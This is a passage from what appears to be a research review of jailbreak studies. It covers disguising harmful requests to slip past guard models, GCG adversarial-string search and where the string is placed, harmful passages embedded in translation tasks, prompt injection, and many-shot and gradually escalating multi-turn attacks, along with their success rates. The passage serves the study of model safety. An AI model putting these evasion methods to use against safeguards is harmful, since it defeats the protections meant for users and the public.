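In *Conceal, Reconstruct, Jailbreak*, Reza, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured more directly how well models can restore disguised requests. They had models from the Qwen3.5 and InternVL3.5 families restore requests disguised in several ways, and a model judge scored how much of the original intent survived. As one measure of concealment, they counted how often a guard model called WildGuard flagged the disguised text. The third method in the table splits a request into sub-questions. The fourth, their own, gives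 the model several copies of a request, each with a different fifth of the characters missing.

| Change to the request | Intent restored (out of 100) | Flagged by WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| All letters reversed | 6.75 | 1.54% |
| Words shuffled | 52.63 | 70.75% |
| Split into sub-questions | 96.00 | 31.44% |
| Copies with characters missing | 98.75 | 8.00% |

Unlike Claude 3.5 Sonnet, these open models could hardly read reversed letters. WildGuard missed most of the reversed requests but caught seven in ten of the shuffled ones. Missing characters hid the request from the guard model, but the language models could still restore it.

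Reza and colleagues call this a tradeoff between reconstruction and concealment. It is easiest to see as a product. If an attack can only succeed when the model recovers the request, then

P(success) = P(recovers the request) × P(complies, given that it recovered it).

A stronger disguise makes the model less likely to recover the request but, if the attack works as intended, more likely to comply with a request it does recover. In an invented example, the model recovers every lightly disguised request but complies with only 5% of them, so the attack succeeds 5% of the time. With a moderate disguise, it recovers 80% of requests and complies with 60% of those, for a success rate of 48%. With a heavy disguise, it recovers only 5% and complies with 90% of those, for a success rate of 4.5%. Success peaks where a little more disguise would reduce recovery by the same proportion as it raises compliance.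 If the model refuses whatever it recovers, there may be no peak, because compliance stays near zero.

Reza and colleagues found such a peak when they varied the share of missing characters. Success generally rose with moderate removal and fell once too little of the request was left. The results on reordering are less clear than these results on deletion. When Zhao and colleagues cut the images for GPT-4o into blocks, the success rate rose from 67.01% with an intact image to 80.41% with four blocks, then fell to 64.94% with 64 blocks. For the text, it was 80.41% when they shuffled whole words and 72.16% when they shuffled tokens, which can break words apart. Both declines fit a peak, but the one for text is weak evidence because the average harmfulness score hardly changed (3.96 for words and 3.95 for tokens).

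The level of disguise at which attacks succeed most often should also depend on the model. A more capable model can recover a more heavily disguised request, so the best level for a small model may be far too light for a large one.

### Impaired reading or narrow safety training

There are two main explanations for why these attacks work. One is that scrambling makes the request harder for the model to interpret, so it fails to detect the harm. The other is that the model interprets the request well enough, but its safety training doesn't extend to text in that form. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), whom Reza and colleagues cite, called this *mismatched generalisation*.

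The explanations lead to different predictions about what happens as models improve. If the problem is impaired reading, a model that reads scrambled text as easily as ordinary text should refuse a request equally often in either form. Attacks might still succeed more often at first, because the weakest models can't recover the request at all, but they should succeed less often as reading improves further. If the problem is narrow safety training, better reading makes a model more vulnerable until its developer widens the training. After that, the attack should fail in the forms the training covers and still work in others.

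Reversal succeeded more often on larger models, while shuffling succeeded less often on the larger model in one family. In *FlipAttack*, reversal without extra help succeeded on 30.58% of requests for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 98.08% for GPT-4 Turbo. In the tests by Reza and colleagues, the success rate of letter reversal rose from 1.47% on the smallest Qwen3.5 and InternVL3.5 models to about 26% on the largest. (The two families have identical rates at their two smallest sizes, which may be an error in the table.) On InternVL3.5, the success rate of shuffling fell from 30.83% per attempt on the smallest model to 11.28% on the largest. The trends may differ because even small models can often read shuffled words, so extra ability mainly helps larger models recognise the harm, whereas with reversed letters it still mainly helps them recover the request.

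Both explanations could also be partly right. A model might begin its answer before it has worked out the request, and recover the meaning only as it writes. Because safety training is concentrated on the first few tokens, that would be too late. If so, working out the request before answering should help. Telling GPT-4o mini to work step by step reduced the success of *FlipAttack* to nearly zero, apparently because the model then identified the task. Liu and colleagues also note that the attack seems less effective on OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers. But the same step-by-step instruction raised the success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 16.92 points, so reasoning doesn't always protect a model and can instead help it restore the request more accurately.

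The tests by Reza and colleagues on newer models favour the second explanation. The table below gives the success rate for a single attempt, or the average over five attempts for methods that involve chance. A Llama 2 model trained to recognise harmful answers classified the responses.

| Model | Letters reversed | Words and image shuffled | Characters missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 5.60% | 1.92% | 11.25% |
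| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.87% | 2.32% | 29.06% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.07% | 1.84% | 10.11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.07% | 23.31% | 80.77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 93.20% | 43.65% | 89.47% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.73% | 6.56% | 87.20% |

Reversal had nearly stopped working on the OpenAI and Anthropic models, but it still worked on both Gemini models. Such a large difference between developers seems more likely to come from safety training than from general ability. Liu and colleagues had reported their attack to Anthropic, and Microsoft had added it to PyRIT, a toolkit for testing models, so developers could have prepared for it. On GPT-5.4-mini, the less familiar disguise with missing characters worked about fifteen times as often as reversal, as one would expect if safety training covered reversal better.

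The comparison has some weaknesses. The five closed models are all smaller or faster versions, so the largest models may behave differently. The tables also don't give the success rate for the same requests in plain form. Each attack came with its own instructions, and their wording certainly affects the results. In another test, Reza and colleagues toned down the instructions for a version of their attack that also uses images, and its average success rate fell from 93.1% to 85.7%.

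A low success rate could also mean that a model misunderstood the request. This is hard to rule out for reversed letters, which smaller models may fail to decode. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's restorations were nearly perfect, which makes misunderstanding a less likely explanation for Claude Haiku 4.5, but the two are different models.

*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) tested ciphers, word replacements and riddles, and counted refusals and misunderstandings separately. With one version of the cipher attack, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 45.8% of the time, misunderstood 37.2% and fully complied 13.5%. With the other version, it refused 95.2% of the time and misunderstood 0.6%. Compliance was low with both versions, but a model that understood more of the requests in the first might have complied more often. To find out whether misreading explains a model's responses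 to reordered text, researchers could give it the same scrambled requests in three separate tests, asking it to restore them, to classify them as harmful or harmless, and to answer them. If the model restores a harmful request and classifies it correctly but still complies, misreading doesn't explain its compliance.

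## Experiments that change a passage's position and surroundings

Another group of experiments leaves the request readable and changes the text around it, whereas scrambling alters the request itself. Some add a string of apparently meaningless tokens and vary whether it comes before or after the request. Others place a harmful passage among harmless ones and vary its position.

### How a search finds an adversarial string

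An *adversarial string* is a sequence of tokens that makes a model more likely to comply when an attacker adds it to a prompt. It usually looks like gibberish, because a program found it by search. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known search method, *greedy coordinate gradient* (GCG).

GCG aims at the opening of the answer. If the request were "Write a poem about the harbour", the target would be something like "Sure, here is a poem about the harbour". For a request x, a string s and a target opening y*, the program tries to minimise the *loss*

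L(s) = −ln p(y* | x, s),

which falls as the target becomes more probable. The target repeats the request because a string that only had to produce "Sure" could succeed by changing the subject, for instance by asking for a joke instead. GCG in effect gets the model to write the opening that a prefilling attack would supply, so the attacker needs no access to the assistant's turn.

The program starts with an arbitrary string and improves it one token at a time. It uses the gradient to estimate roughly how much each possible token swap would lower the loss. It then takes the most promising swaps, runs the model on a random sample of them, keeps the one with the lowest loss, and repeats. Zou and colleagues used strings of 20 tokens and 500 rounds. The search requires the model's weights, but the finished string can be used without them, and some strings found on small open models also worked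 on commercial ones.

Zou and colleagues put the string after the request, and most later work has followed them. They wanted one string that would work with any request, so the search had to leave the request untouched. A string they optimised on 25 requests for Llama-2-7B-Chat also worked on 84% of 100 new ones. But a string placed before the request would also leave it untouched, and the algorithm accepts any set of positions, so putting the string at the end is only a convention.

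A string may work differently at the start of a prompt than at the end, because tokens draw only on earlier ones. At the start, it can change how the model processes every word of the request, while at the end it can affect only what comes afterwards. Possibly for this reason, a model's later layers give less attention to a successful string at the start than to one at the end, a difference that *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) reports.

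### Strings at the start and at the end

Eddoubi and colleagues ran GCG on five open models with about 7 billion parameters each, using 100 requests from AdvBench. They optimised some strings for the start of the prompt and others for the end, then tested every string in both places. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. The table gives the success rate in the place each string was optimised for, and the rate when success in either place counts.

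| Model | Start strings, at the start | Start strings, either place | End strings, at the end | End strings, either place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 61% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35% | 36% | 40% | 41% |
| Vicuna 7B | 83% | 99% | 91% | 97% |

With one attempt each, the strings at the end did slightly better on average (56% against 52%). They did much better on Mistral and much worse on Qwen. The gaps on the other three models were at most 8 points, which could be chance with only 100 requests. Chance in the search also affects how well a string works. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports that 1,200 GCG strings for one small model varied in strength. A fair test of position therefore needs many strings for each place.

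Eddoubi and colleagues put more weight on the "either place" columns, and conclude that tests with a fixed position underestimate the danger. That is true for an attacker who can try both places, but these columns count two attempts, so they don't show that position causes the gain. Zou and colleagues had already found a similar gain by trying several strings without moving them. On GPT-4, their best single string worked on 34.5% of requests, while at least one of several strings worked on 46.9%.

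The models in the position test always chose the most probable next token, so repeating a prompt would have produced the same response. But a different string in the same position would also have given the attack another attempt. If two strings each worked on 83% of requests, independently of each other, at least one would work on 97%. Vicuna's 99% is only slightly higher, although two real strings would probably fall short of 97% because they tend to fail on the same requests.

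The paper doesn't give the success rate in the other position alone, but the published figures put bounds on it. If a string works on a share A of requests in its original position and on a share E in at least one of the two positions, its success rate in the other position must lie between E − A and E. For Vicuna's start strings, this range is 16% to 99%, so we can tell almost nothing about whether moving them helped or hurt.

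The same calculation is more informative for strings that Eddoubi and colleagues optimised on one model and tested on another. Strings optimised for the end of the prompt on the four other models worked on only 15% to 25% of requests when placed at the end of Vicuna's prompt.

| End strings optimised on | At the end of Vicuna's prompt | Either place | At the start, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 25% | 61% | 36% |
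| Qwen | 15% | 52% | 37% |
| Mistral | 19% | 63% | 44% |
| Llama 2 | 24% | 73% | 49% |

In every row, the string must have done better at the start than in the position it was optimised for. This compares one attempt with one attempt, so it is good evidence that position has an effect, at least on Vicuna. On the other target models, allowing a second position added at most 15 points.

Start strings from the same four models worked on 48% to 54% of requests at the start of Vicuna's prompt. Strings from different models, including some optimised for the end of the prompt, did about equally well there, which is odd. Possibly the exact tokens matter little and any strange text in front of a request weakens Vicuna's refusals. Random tokens in the same place would test this, but the study reports no results for random tokens or for the requests alone.

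A string can also go inside the request. Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SlotGCG*, inserted five tokens into every possible gap in 50 AdvBench requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, one gap at a time, and ran 100 rounds of GCG for each. The end never gave the lowest loss. A request of 14 tokens has 15 gaps, so if all gaps were equally good, the end would give the lowest loss for about three of the 50 requests, and the chance of it never doing so would be only about 3%. The end therefore seems to be a poor place for the string on this model. However, a lower loss only means that a compliant opening is more likely, which doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. Inserting tokens in the middle also breaks up the request, which may have its own effect, as the shuffling experiments suggest.

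Jeong and colleagues then spread 20 tokens over several gaps and measured how often the models gave harmful answers. GCG's success rate rose from 52% to 80% on Llama-2-7B and from 56% to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B, but stayed at 86% on Mistral and 68% on Qwen-2.5. These results, like those of Eddoubi and colleagues, vary so much between models that a general ranking of positions seems impossible.

### Harmful passages in harmless tasks

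Harmful text in a prompt is sometimes material for the model to work on, as when a user asks for a translation of a document that contains a hateful passage. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to perform nine ordinary tasks, such as translating, summarising or explaining, on 1,357 harmful passages. Translation produced harmful output most often, in 51.2% of cases on average. Newer models did not always do better. Across all tasks, the rate was 35.5% for GPT-5.2 and 21.7% for the older GPT-4 Turbo.

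To test position, the researchers shortened 94 hateful passages to about 100 tokens each and combined each one with four harmless passages of the same length. They moved the hateful passage through all five slots, keeping the total length the same, and asked six of the older models to translate the whole text. Each model answered each prompt once, with almost no randomness, and people read the answers. This design isolates the effect of position much better than counting success in either of two places.

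The effect of placing the passage in the middle varied across the six models. Llama 3 produced harmful translations most often when the passage was in the third slot (80.0%), and Llama 2 when it was in the fourth (51.1%). On Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate fell in the middle because the models left the passage out of the translation, not because they refused.

Chu and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects. When a passage is in the middle, the model is less likely to refuse to translate it but more likely to leave it out. Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo rarely refuse such translations anyway, so only the omissions show. In models with stronger protection, the drop in refusals outweighs the omissions. This seems plausible, and it means that a low success rate at some position isn't evidence of safety until someone has separated refusals from omissions.

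The last slot produced comparatively few harmful translations, and on Gemma and GPT-4 Turbo it had the lowest rate of all. The most obvious reason is that the instruction came before the documents, so a passage in the last slot stood directly before the answer, where the model might attend to it more. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) similarly found that an attack placing a harmful request inside a long harmless text worked best with the request at the beginning and much less well with it at the end.

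Whether a model notices a passage can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025), models told to look for harmful sentences generally found them more reliably at the beginning than elsewhere. However, a model that is looking for harmful text may search a document differently from one that is translating it. When Chu and colleagues told models to check for safety before translating, the rate of harmful translations fell below 5% on five of the six models. So the models could mostly recognise the passages, and position may affect whether they do so without being told.

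The last slot was still hard to attack, which suggests that refusal is often determined while the model processes the prompt, before it writes anything. A model that translates in order has already written four harmless translations when it reaches the last passage, so it is far past the opening tokens where refusals usually happen. If anything, shallow safety training would therefore make the last slot easier to attack.

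Chu and colleagues also changed the surroundings while always putting harmful text first. They built texts from ten passages, about 1,000 tokens in total, and replaced harmless passages with further copies of the harmful one. Going from one harmful passage to ten lowered the rate of harmful translations by 48.9 percentage points on Gemma, 34.4 on Llama 2, 28.9 on Llama 3 and 32.2 on GPT-4 Turbo. On GPT-4 Turbo, the rate was also 30 points lower with five different harmful passages than with five copies of the same one. Models are therefore more likely to translate a little harmful text when most of the text around it is harmless, even if the harmful text comes first.

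Length by itself mattered less. Repeating a passage many times had little effect on most models, although the rate rose by up to 21.1 points on Llama 3 near the longest input it could handle. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) put explicit harmful requests into long texts, and the average share of safe responses fell only from 100% with no added text to 96% with 16,000 tokens and 95% with 64,000. The share fell sharply when the model had to piece the request together from fragments spread through the text.

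### One harmful item in a list

*SequentialBreak* (Saiem, Shanto and colleagues, 2024) tested an early attack of this kind, which places one harmful task among harmless ones in a single prompt. The tasks were presented in three settings (a list of questions, an unfinished dialogue and a game with several levels), with two versions of each. Most versions succeeded more than 80% of the time on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, with a single query.

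The setting made a large difference. On Llama 3, one version of the dialogue succeeded in 99% of cases and the other in 35%, according to the GPT-4o judge. In the question and dialogue settings, the researchers also reworded each harmful request to fit. By default, the attack puts the harmful item in the second half of the series, which is a favourable position. These headline results therefore combine the effects of a story, new wording, surrounding harmless items and position.

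The researchers also moved the harmful item through the six levels of one game. The game setting didn't require them to reword the request.

| Level with the harmful item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2% | 59% | 59% | 80% | 75% | 74% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76% | 88% | 86% | 91% | 98% | 90% |

For Llama 3, the step from the first level to the second is too large to be chance. The game was the same in both cases, so the story alone can't have caused the attack to succeed. The story may be nearly sufficient for Gemma 2, which already complied 76% of the time at the first level. (Without a result for the plain requests, it is also possible that this small model would have answered many of them anyway.)

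Saiem and colleagues attribute the attack's success to the harmless items, which they think draw the model's attention away from the harmful one. The low success rate at the first level fits another explanation just as well, that the harmful item's place in the answer matters. At the first level, the model reaches the harmful item at the start of its answer, where safety training is strongest. From the second level on, it has already written a harmless solution and is partway through a cooperative answer, much as if an attacker had prefilled the opening. One could test this by keeping the harmful item in the first level and asking the model to solve the levels in reverse order. The success rate should stay low if the cause is distraction while reading, and rise if it is the place in the answer.

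The differences between the later levels deserve less weight. Saiem and colleagues describe the fall from 80% at the fourth level to 74% at the sixth as expected, but the fall amounts to six requests out of 100, and Gemma 2 peaked at the fifth level.

Even within one game, the test doesn't fully separate position from surroundings. The harmful item replaces the harmless task at its level, so each position leaves a different set of harmless tasks. A test of the number of levels has a similar problem. Success on Llama 3 rose from 57% with three levels to 78% with seven, but longer games also contain more text, and the default rule tends to put the harmful item later in them.

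### Separating position from framing

A better experiment would put the same passages in every possible order, which keeps the set of passages and the length constant. Five passages have 120 orders, and each passage stands in a given slot in 24 of them. Averaging over those 24 cancels out the influence of any particular neighbour, because the other four passages appear in every possible arrangement. Testing each of the 94 hateful passages from Chu and colleagues this way would take 11,280 answers per model. A smaller version would use only five orders, chosen so that each passage stands in each slot once, but some passages would then follow each other more often than others.

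Each order should also get the same number of answers, and the results should be reported as a success rate for each slot. Counting an attack as successful when any of the 120 orders works will make almost every model look vulnerable, whether or not order matters. For adversarial strings, the results should cover all four combinations of the place used in the search and the place used in the test, with one attempt each, alongside results for random tokens and for the plain request.

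These tests would all use a single framing. To find out how framing interacts with position, researchers would repeat the whole set of orders with another framing. The strongest evidence that this interaction matters comes from experiments on *prompt injection*, in which an outsider hides instructions in a document that a model reads for someone else. Those experiments have the same structure, but they measure whether the model obeys the wrong person, so their numbers don't apply to refusals.

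In *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026), coding assistants obeyed a plainly worded instruction in 8% of cases when it was at the beginning of a file, 4% in the middle and 2% at the end. When the framing imitated the format of a chat, they obeyed it in 6%, 7% and 20% of cases. The end was therefore the least effective position for an attack with the first framing and the most effective with the second, so testing only one framing would give a misleading picture of how position matters. Averaging the two gives 7%, 5.5% and 11%, which hides the reversal.

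Studies may disagree partly because moving a passage can also change its surroundings. *LongPIBench* (2026) reports that injected instructions worked better in the middle or at the end of a document than at the front, with success rising from 53% to 87% in a code review task. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), one type of injection worked on Kimi K2.6 in 53% to 61% of cases when placed inside the document, compared with 6% just before it and 3% just after it. Moving the injection outside the document changed its surroundings as well as its position. On GPT-5.5, the same injection worked in at most 8% of cases.

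*Where You Inject Matters* (2026) comes closest to the full control. It reports 1,440 tests across all 24 orders in which an AI agent could read its sources. The attack's success rate hardly changed with the reading order, but it did depend on which source contained the instruction and where in that source the instruction stood. Testing only one order could easily have made a difference between sources look like an effect of reading order. None of the experiments on refusals described above tested every order, so it is still uncertain how much position alone affects refusals.

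## Experiments that rearrange the turns of a conversation

A conversation is harder to rearrange than a document because the model writes half of it. If someone sends the same five messages in a different order, the model's replies change too, and the model reads those replies before it answers the last message.

*SoK*, a review of 45 multi-turn attacks, gives two explanations for why a model may comply late in a conversation with a request it would refuse at the start. The *accumulation hypothesis* is that a long text weakens refusal whatever its order. The *organisation hypothesis* is that the order of the messages matters even when the length stays the same.

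Suppose a bookshop's chatbot refuses to give away the endings of novels. If only accumulation matters, nine questions about delivery times should make it as likely to reveal an ending as nine questions that lead from the novel's setting to its last chapter. If organisation matters, the second set should work better, but lose its advantage when shuffled. Both explanations could be partly right. The difference matters for monitoring, among other things, because software that checks one message at a time can't detect a sequence.

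### Gradual escalation and many-shot prompts

Each of the two explanations is associated with a well-known attack from 2024. Crescendo, by Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, starts with harmless questions and gradually steers the conversation towards the harmful request. It writes each message in response to the model's latest reply (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *MT-JailBench*). Crescendo's success doesn't prove that order matters, because the extra text and the model's cooperative replies could also contribute.

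Many-shot jailbreaking, by Anil and colleagues, uses a single long prompt. The attacker fills it with examples in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the real request. Anil and colleagues found that the number of examples, n, predicts how improbable the harmful answer is. According to *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), which replicated the result on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the relationship is a power law, which in its simplest form is

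−ln p(harmful answer) ≈ C / nᵃ,

where C and a are constants that depend on the model and the type of request. As an invented example, take a = 0.5, so that four times as many examples halve the left-hand side. If the harmful answer starts with a probability of 0.01%, quadrupling the examples raises it to 1%, quadrupling them again raises it to 10%, and a third time to about 32%.

This apparent accumulation may be imitation, because the examples all show the same behaviour. Language models readily continue patterns in their prompts, so a longer prompt may work better only because it repeats the pattern more often. To separate the two effects, an experiment has to keep the prompt's length fixed and change its content.

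### Long prompts without harmful examples

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families. They built prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, each containing examples followed by one of 50 harmful requests that models had refused without any examples. They ran every test five times, shuffling the examples each time, and averaged the results, so no particular order can explain them.

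Success depended more on the length of the prompt than on the number of examples in it. Prompts of the same total length gave similar patterns whether they contained 128, 512 or 2,048 examples. Harmless questions and answers weakened refusal about as much as harmful ones, and on the Llama models they weakened it more. Repeating one harmless example many times also worked, as did meaningless placeholder text. Harmless examples might still teach a model to answer whatever comes next, as Kim and colleagues suggest. The placeholder result is the best evidence for accumulation because that text has no questions or answers to imitate.

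However, success didn't rise steadily with length, as a simple version of the hypothesis would predict. With question-and-answer examples, it typically peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the longest input the models could handle. Most of the prompts also began with an instruction that pushed the model to comply. When the researchers used a safe instruction instead, the models resisted, apart from some rise in success near the maximum length. Long text may therefore do most of its damage in combination with another attack. That would also explain why length alone hardly weakened refusal of explicit requests in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*

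More recent many-shot results vary a lot between models. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) tested between 32 and 256 harmful examples. The success rate on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 22.0% to 39.5%, while on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it peaked at 63.5% with 64 examples. With 256 examples, the success rate was 10.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3. Adding one fixed example of safe behaviour kept the success rate stable as the number of harmful examples grew. This suggests that length alone doesn't explain the weakened refusal, since the added example made the prompt slightly longer.

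### Escalation compared with repetition

*SoK* tested the two hypotheses on real conversations. In the first experiment, the attacker pursued the 100 harmful goals in JailbreakBench in three ways. It asked directly, repeated the request up to ten times with slightly different wording, or started with safe questions on a related topic and gradually became more explicit. The escalating conversations had at most ten turns and followed an attack called Foot-in-the-Door. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5, and an attack counted as successful if any answer scored at least 4.

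| Model | Direct request | Repeated request | Gradual escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Escalation helped a great deal on all four models, while repetition hardly helped. The researchers conclude that the organisation of a conversation has an effect beyond that of its length. The result is evidence against the idea that any long conversation will work, but the two conversations differ in content as well as order, since the repetitive one consists of ten versions of a harmful request and the escalating one consists mostly of milder questions.

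The escalating and repeated-request conversations also differ in what the model has said. Each failed repetition leaves a refusal in the conversation, which probably makes another refusal more likely. This may put the repeated request at a disadvantage unrelated to the order of the user's messages. A fairer comparison would make the ten attempts in ten separate conversations. If each attempt on GPT-4o had an independent 12% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 72% of the time, about as often as escalation did. The true figure would be lower because requests vary in difficulty, but without the comparison we can't tell how much of the gain comes from escalation.

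The high rates for Foot-in-the-Door may also be partly due to a lenient judge. When Zhang and colleagues ran this attack on GPT-4o with 159 harmful requests, it succeeded on 86.8% according to the attack's own judge, but on only 17.6% when three judges had to agree. *SoK* used a different judge, so the drop might be smaller there. A stricter judge would also lower the rates for direct and repeated requests.

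### The same number of turns in different orders

The second experiment comes closer to isolating order. The attacker asked a series of preliminary questions before each of 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. These questions came from a collection that labels each one with a level of malice. The researchers kept the number of turns fixed, while the level of malice rose from turn to turn, stayed low throughout, or varied in random order across the same set of levels.

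| Model | Rising | Repeated low | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13b | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

The rising and random conversations contain the same mix of levels, so the gap between them is the best measure of the effect of order. The gap is 72 points on both Vicuna models and 34 on Llama-3, far too large to be due to chance. On the other four models it is between 0 and 14 points. Each request counts for 2 points, so even the largest of these gaps, on ChatGLM, is a difference of seven requests and could be due to chance.

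In *SoK*, the rising order had the highest success rate on four of the seven models. It tied with repeated low-level questions on both Vicunas and with random order on Mistral, so the paper's claim that it did best on all seven is overstated. The ties rule out any single explanation of why the rising order works. On Llama-3, a conversation that stayed at a low level did no better than one in random order, so the rise itself seems to help. On Vicuna, the rise added nothing, and random order made the attack less successful.

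Vicuna's result may arise because a random order can put a very malicious question near the start. If the model refuses it, the refusal remains in the conversation and makes later refusals more likely. Mildly malicious questions never provoke that first refusal, and a series that grows more malicious delays it. The researchers could check this by comparing randomly ordered conversations with and without an early refusal. Mistral may have had little protection to lose. Subtracting the gains that *SoK* reports for each arrangement from the final rates gives a starting rate of 68% for Mistral, compared with 0% to 2% for Llama-3.

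Even on Llama-3, the gain may come only from the question just before the final request, rather than from the order of the whole series. A rising series always puts its most malicious question there, whereas a random series does so only sometimes. Shuffling the earlier questions while keeping that one in place would separate the two explanations.

The results are also less stable than they appear in the table. In a later test of how the best pacing varies between models, the same researchers again used a steadily rising series with the same models and requests. Five models came within 4 points of their earlier rates, but Llama-3 fell from 82% to 68% and ChatGLM rose from 74% to 96%. ChatGLM's 22-point change is larger than the range of its results in the order test. The two tests may have used different numbers of steps, but differences of 10 or 15 points between arrangements deserve little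 weight until someone repeats the experiment.

Finally, conversations with the same number of turns can still differ in their replies and in the amount of text. A helpful answer is usually much longer than a refusal, so conversations that go well for the attacker also become longer, and what looks like an effect of order could partly be an effect of accumulated text. Researchers could avoid this by recording a set of questions with the model's replies, then putting these same exchanges into the history in different orders before the final request. Only the order of the text would then differ between conditions. Each question would have to make sense without the others.

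### When the harmful message appears

Another approach is to look for patterns in an automated attacker's past conversations. In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a guard model to label each of the attacker's messages as safe, controversial or unsafe, and compared successful conversations with failed ones of the same length, for example five turns. Successful conversations tended to begin with safe messages and contain more harmful ones later. In some failed conversations, the attacker asked for something harmful too early, and in others its messages were still harmless near the end.

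This fits the organisation hypothesis, but the comparison is observational. The attacker chose each message after reading the model's replies, so the timing of a harmful message could depend on how the conversation was going. If the model refuses at the second turn, the attacker may retreat to harmless questions and never succeed, in which case the late harmless messages would be a result of the failure. The difficulty of the request could also affect both timing and outcome, since some requests that are hard to approach indirectly are also the ones models refuse most firmly.

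Stopping each attack as soon as it succeeded also creates a selection effect. In a successful five-turn conversation, the first four turns must have failed. A sample of these conversations therefore excludes those where a harmful message succeeded on the first or second turn, which makes early harmful messages look less effective than they are. To measure the effect of timing, researchers would have to assign the turn of the harmful message at random.

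In another test, He and colleagues removed one earlier exchange at a time, kept the attacker's final message and had the model answer it again. In conversations where the attack had succeeded, removing an exchange turned the harmful answer into a safe one in 47.1% of cases. In conversations where it had failed, removing an exchange led to a harmful answer in only 5.9% of cases. The researchers infer that a few turns drive an attack's success.

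The figure of 47.1% is probably too high, because models choose their words partly at random. If a successful conversation would succeed again only 60% of the time with nothing removed, 40% of exchanges would appear critical even if none had any effect. Having the model answer the final message again with the full history would provide the missing baseline. The method can also miss exchanges that matter, for instance when two serve the same purpose and either is enough. Because the remaining exchanges keep their order, the method mainly tests the effect of the conversation's content and shows little about the effect of its order.

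The effect of an early refusal seems to depend on the model. When Qwen2.5-7B refused in the first two turns of a five-turn conversation, the attack could still succeed later, but on gpt-oss-20b it rarely did. This may be because refusals make further refusals more likely in some models, though harder requests could produce the same pattern.

### Successes on the first turn

In *PsychJail* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), most successful attacks worked on the first turn, which suggests that they did not need a long build-up. The researchers trained a small model to attack four open models using tactics from the psychology of persuasion, with up to five turns per conversation. The attack succeeded on about 80% to 94% of 543 harmful requests, depending on the target model. For every target, successful attacks took a median of one turn and an average of between 1.20 and 1.37.

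| Model | Success by turn 1 | By turn 2 | By turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.2% | 78.3% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.5% | 90.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 64.3% | 79.9% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.2% | 91.0% | 93.6% |

The attacker's successes came early partly because of how it was trained. The reward for a success was divided by the turn number, so a success on the first turn earned twice as much as one on the second. When Feng and colleagues removed this incentive, successes came later and the average success rate on Qwen2.5-7B fell slightly, from 93.0% to 90.4%. An attacker trained with a different reward might have built up more slowly and succeeded about as often.

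Even so, most of these requests needed no build-up. The researchers had argued that their reward wouldn't reduce the attack to a single turn, because a model with safety training would refuse a harmful request made without preparation. Yet 63% to 71% of the requests succeeded on the first turn, so the wording and framing of that one message must have been enough. A second turn added 11 to 28 percentage points, but it also gave the attacker a second attempt.

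Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *ADVERSA*, found something similar on Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Attacks succeeded in four of 15 conversations, three on the first turn and one on the second, although each conversation could last ten turns. In the others, the models' answers varied at first, then settled into refusals by turns six to ten. This is the opposite of what we would expect if attacks worked by accumulation. But 15 conversations is a very small sample, and the attacking model had trained only on single messages, so it may have been poor at sustaining an attack.

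*David vs. Goliath* (2026) also found little benefit from extra turns in a direct comparison. It trained one AI agent to manipulate another, using either a single message or up to three. On the hardest tasks, the success rate peaked at 73.1% with one message and 77.4% with three. Both versions of the attacker settled on prompts of about 70 tokens, even though the single-message version was allowed more text. However, three turns leave little room for gradual escalation, and manipulating an agent may differ from obtaining a harmful answer in a chat.

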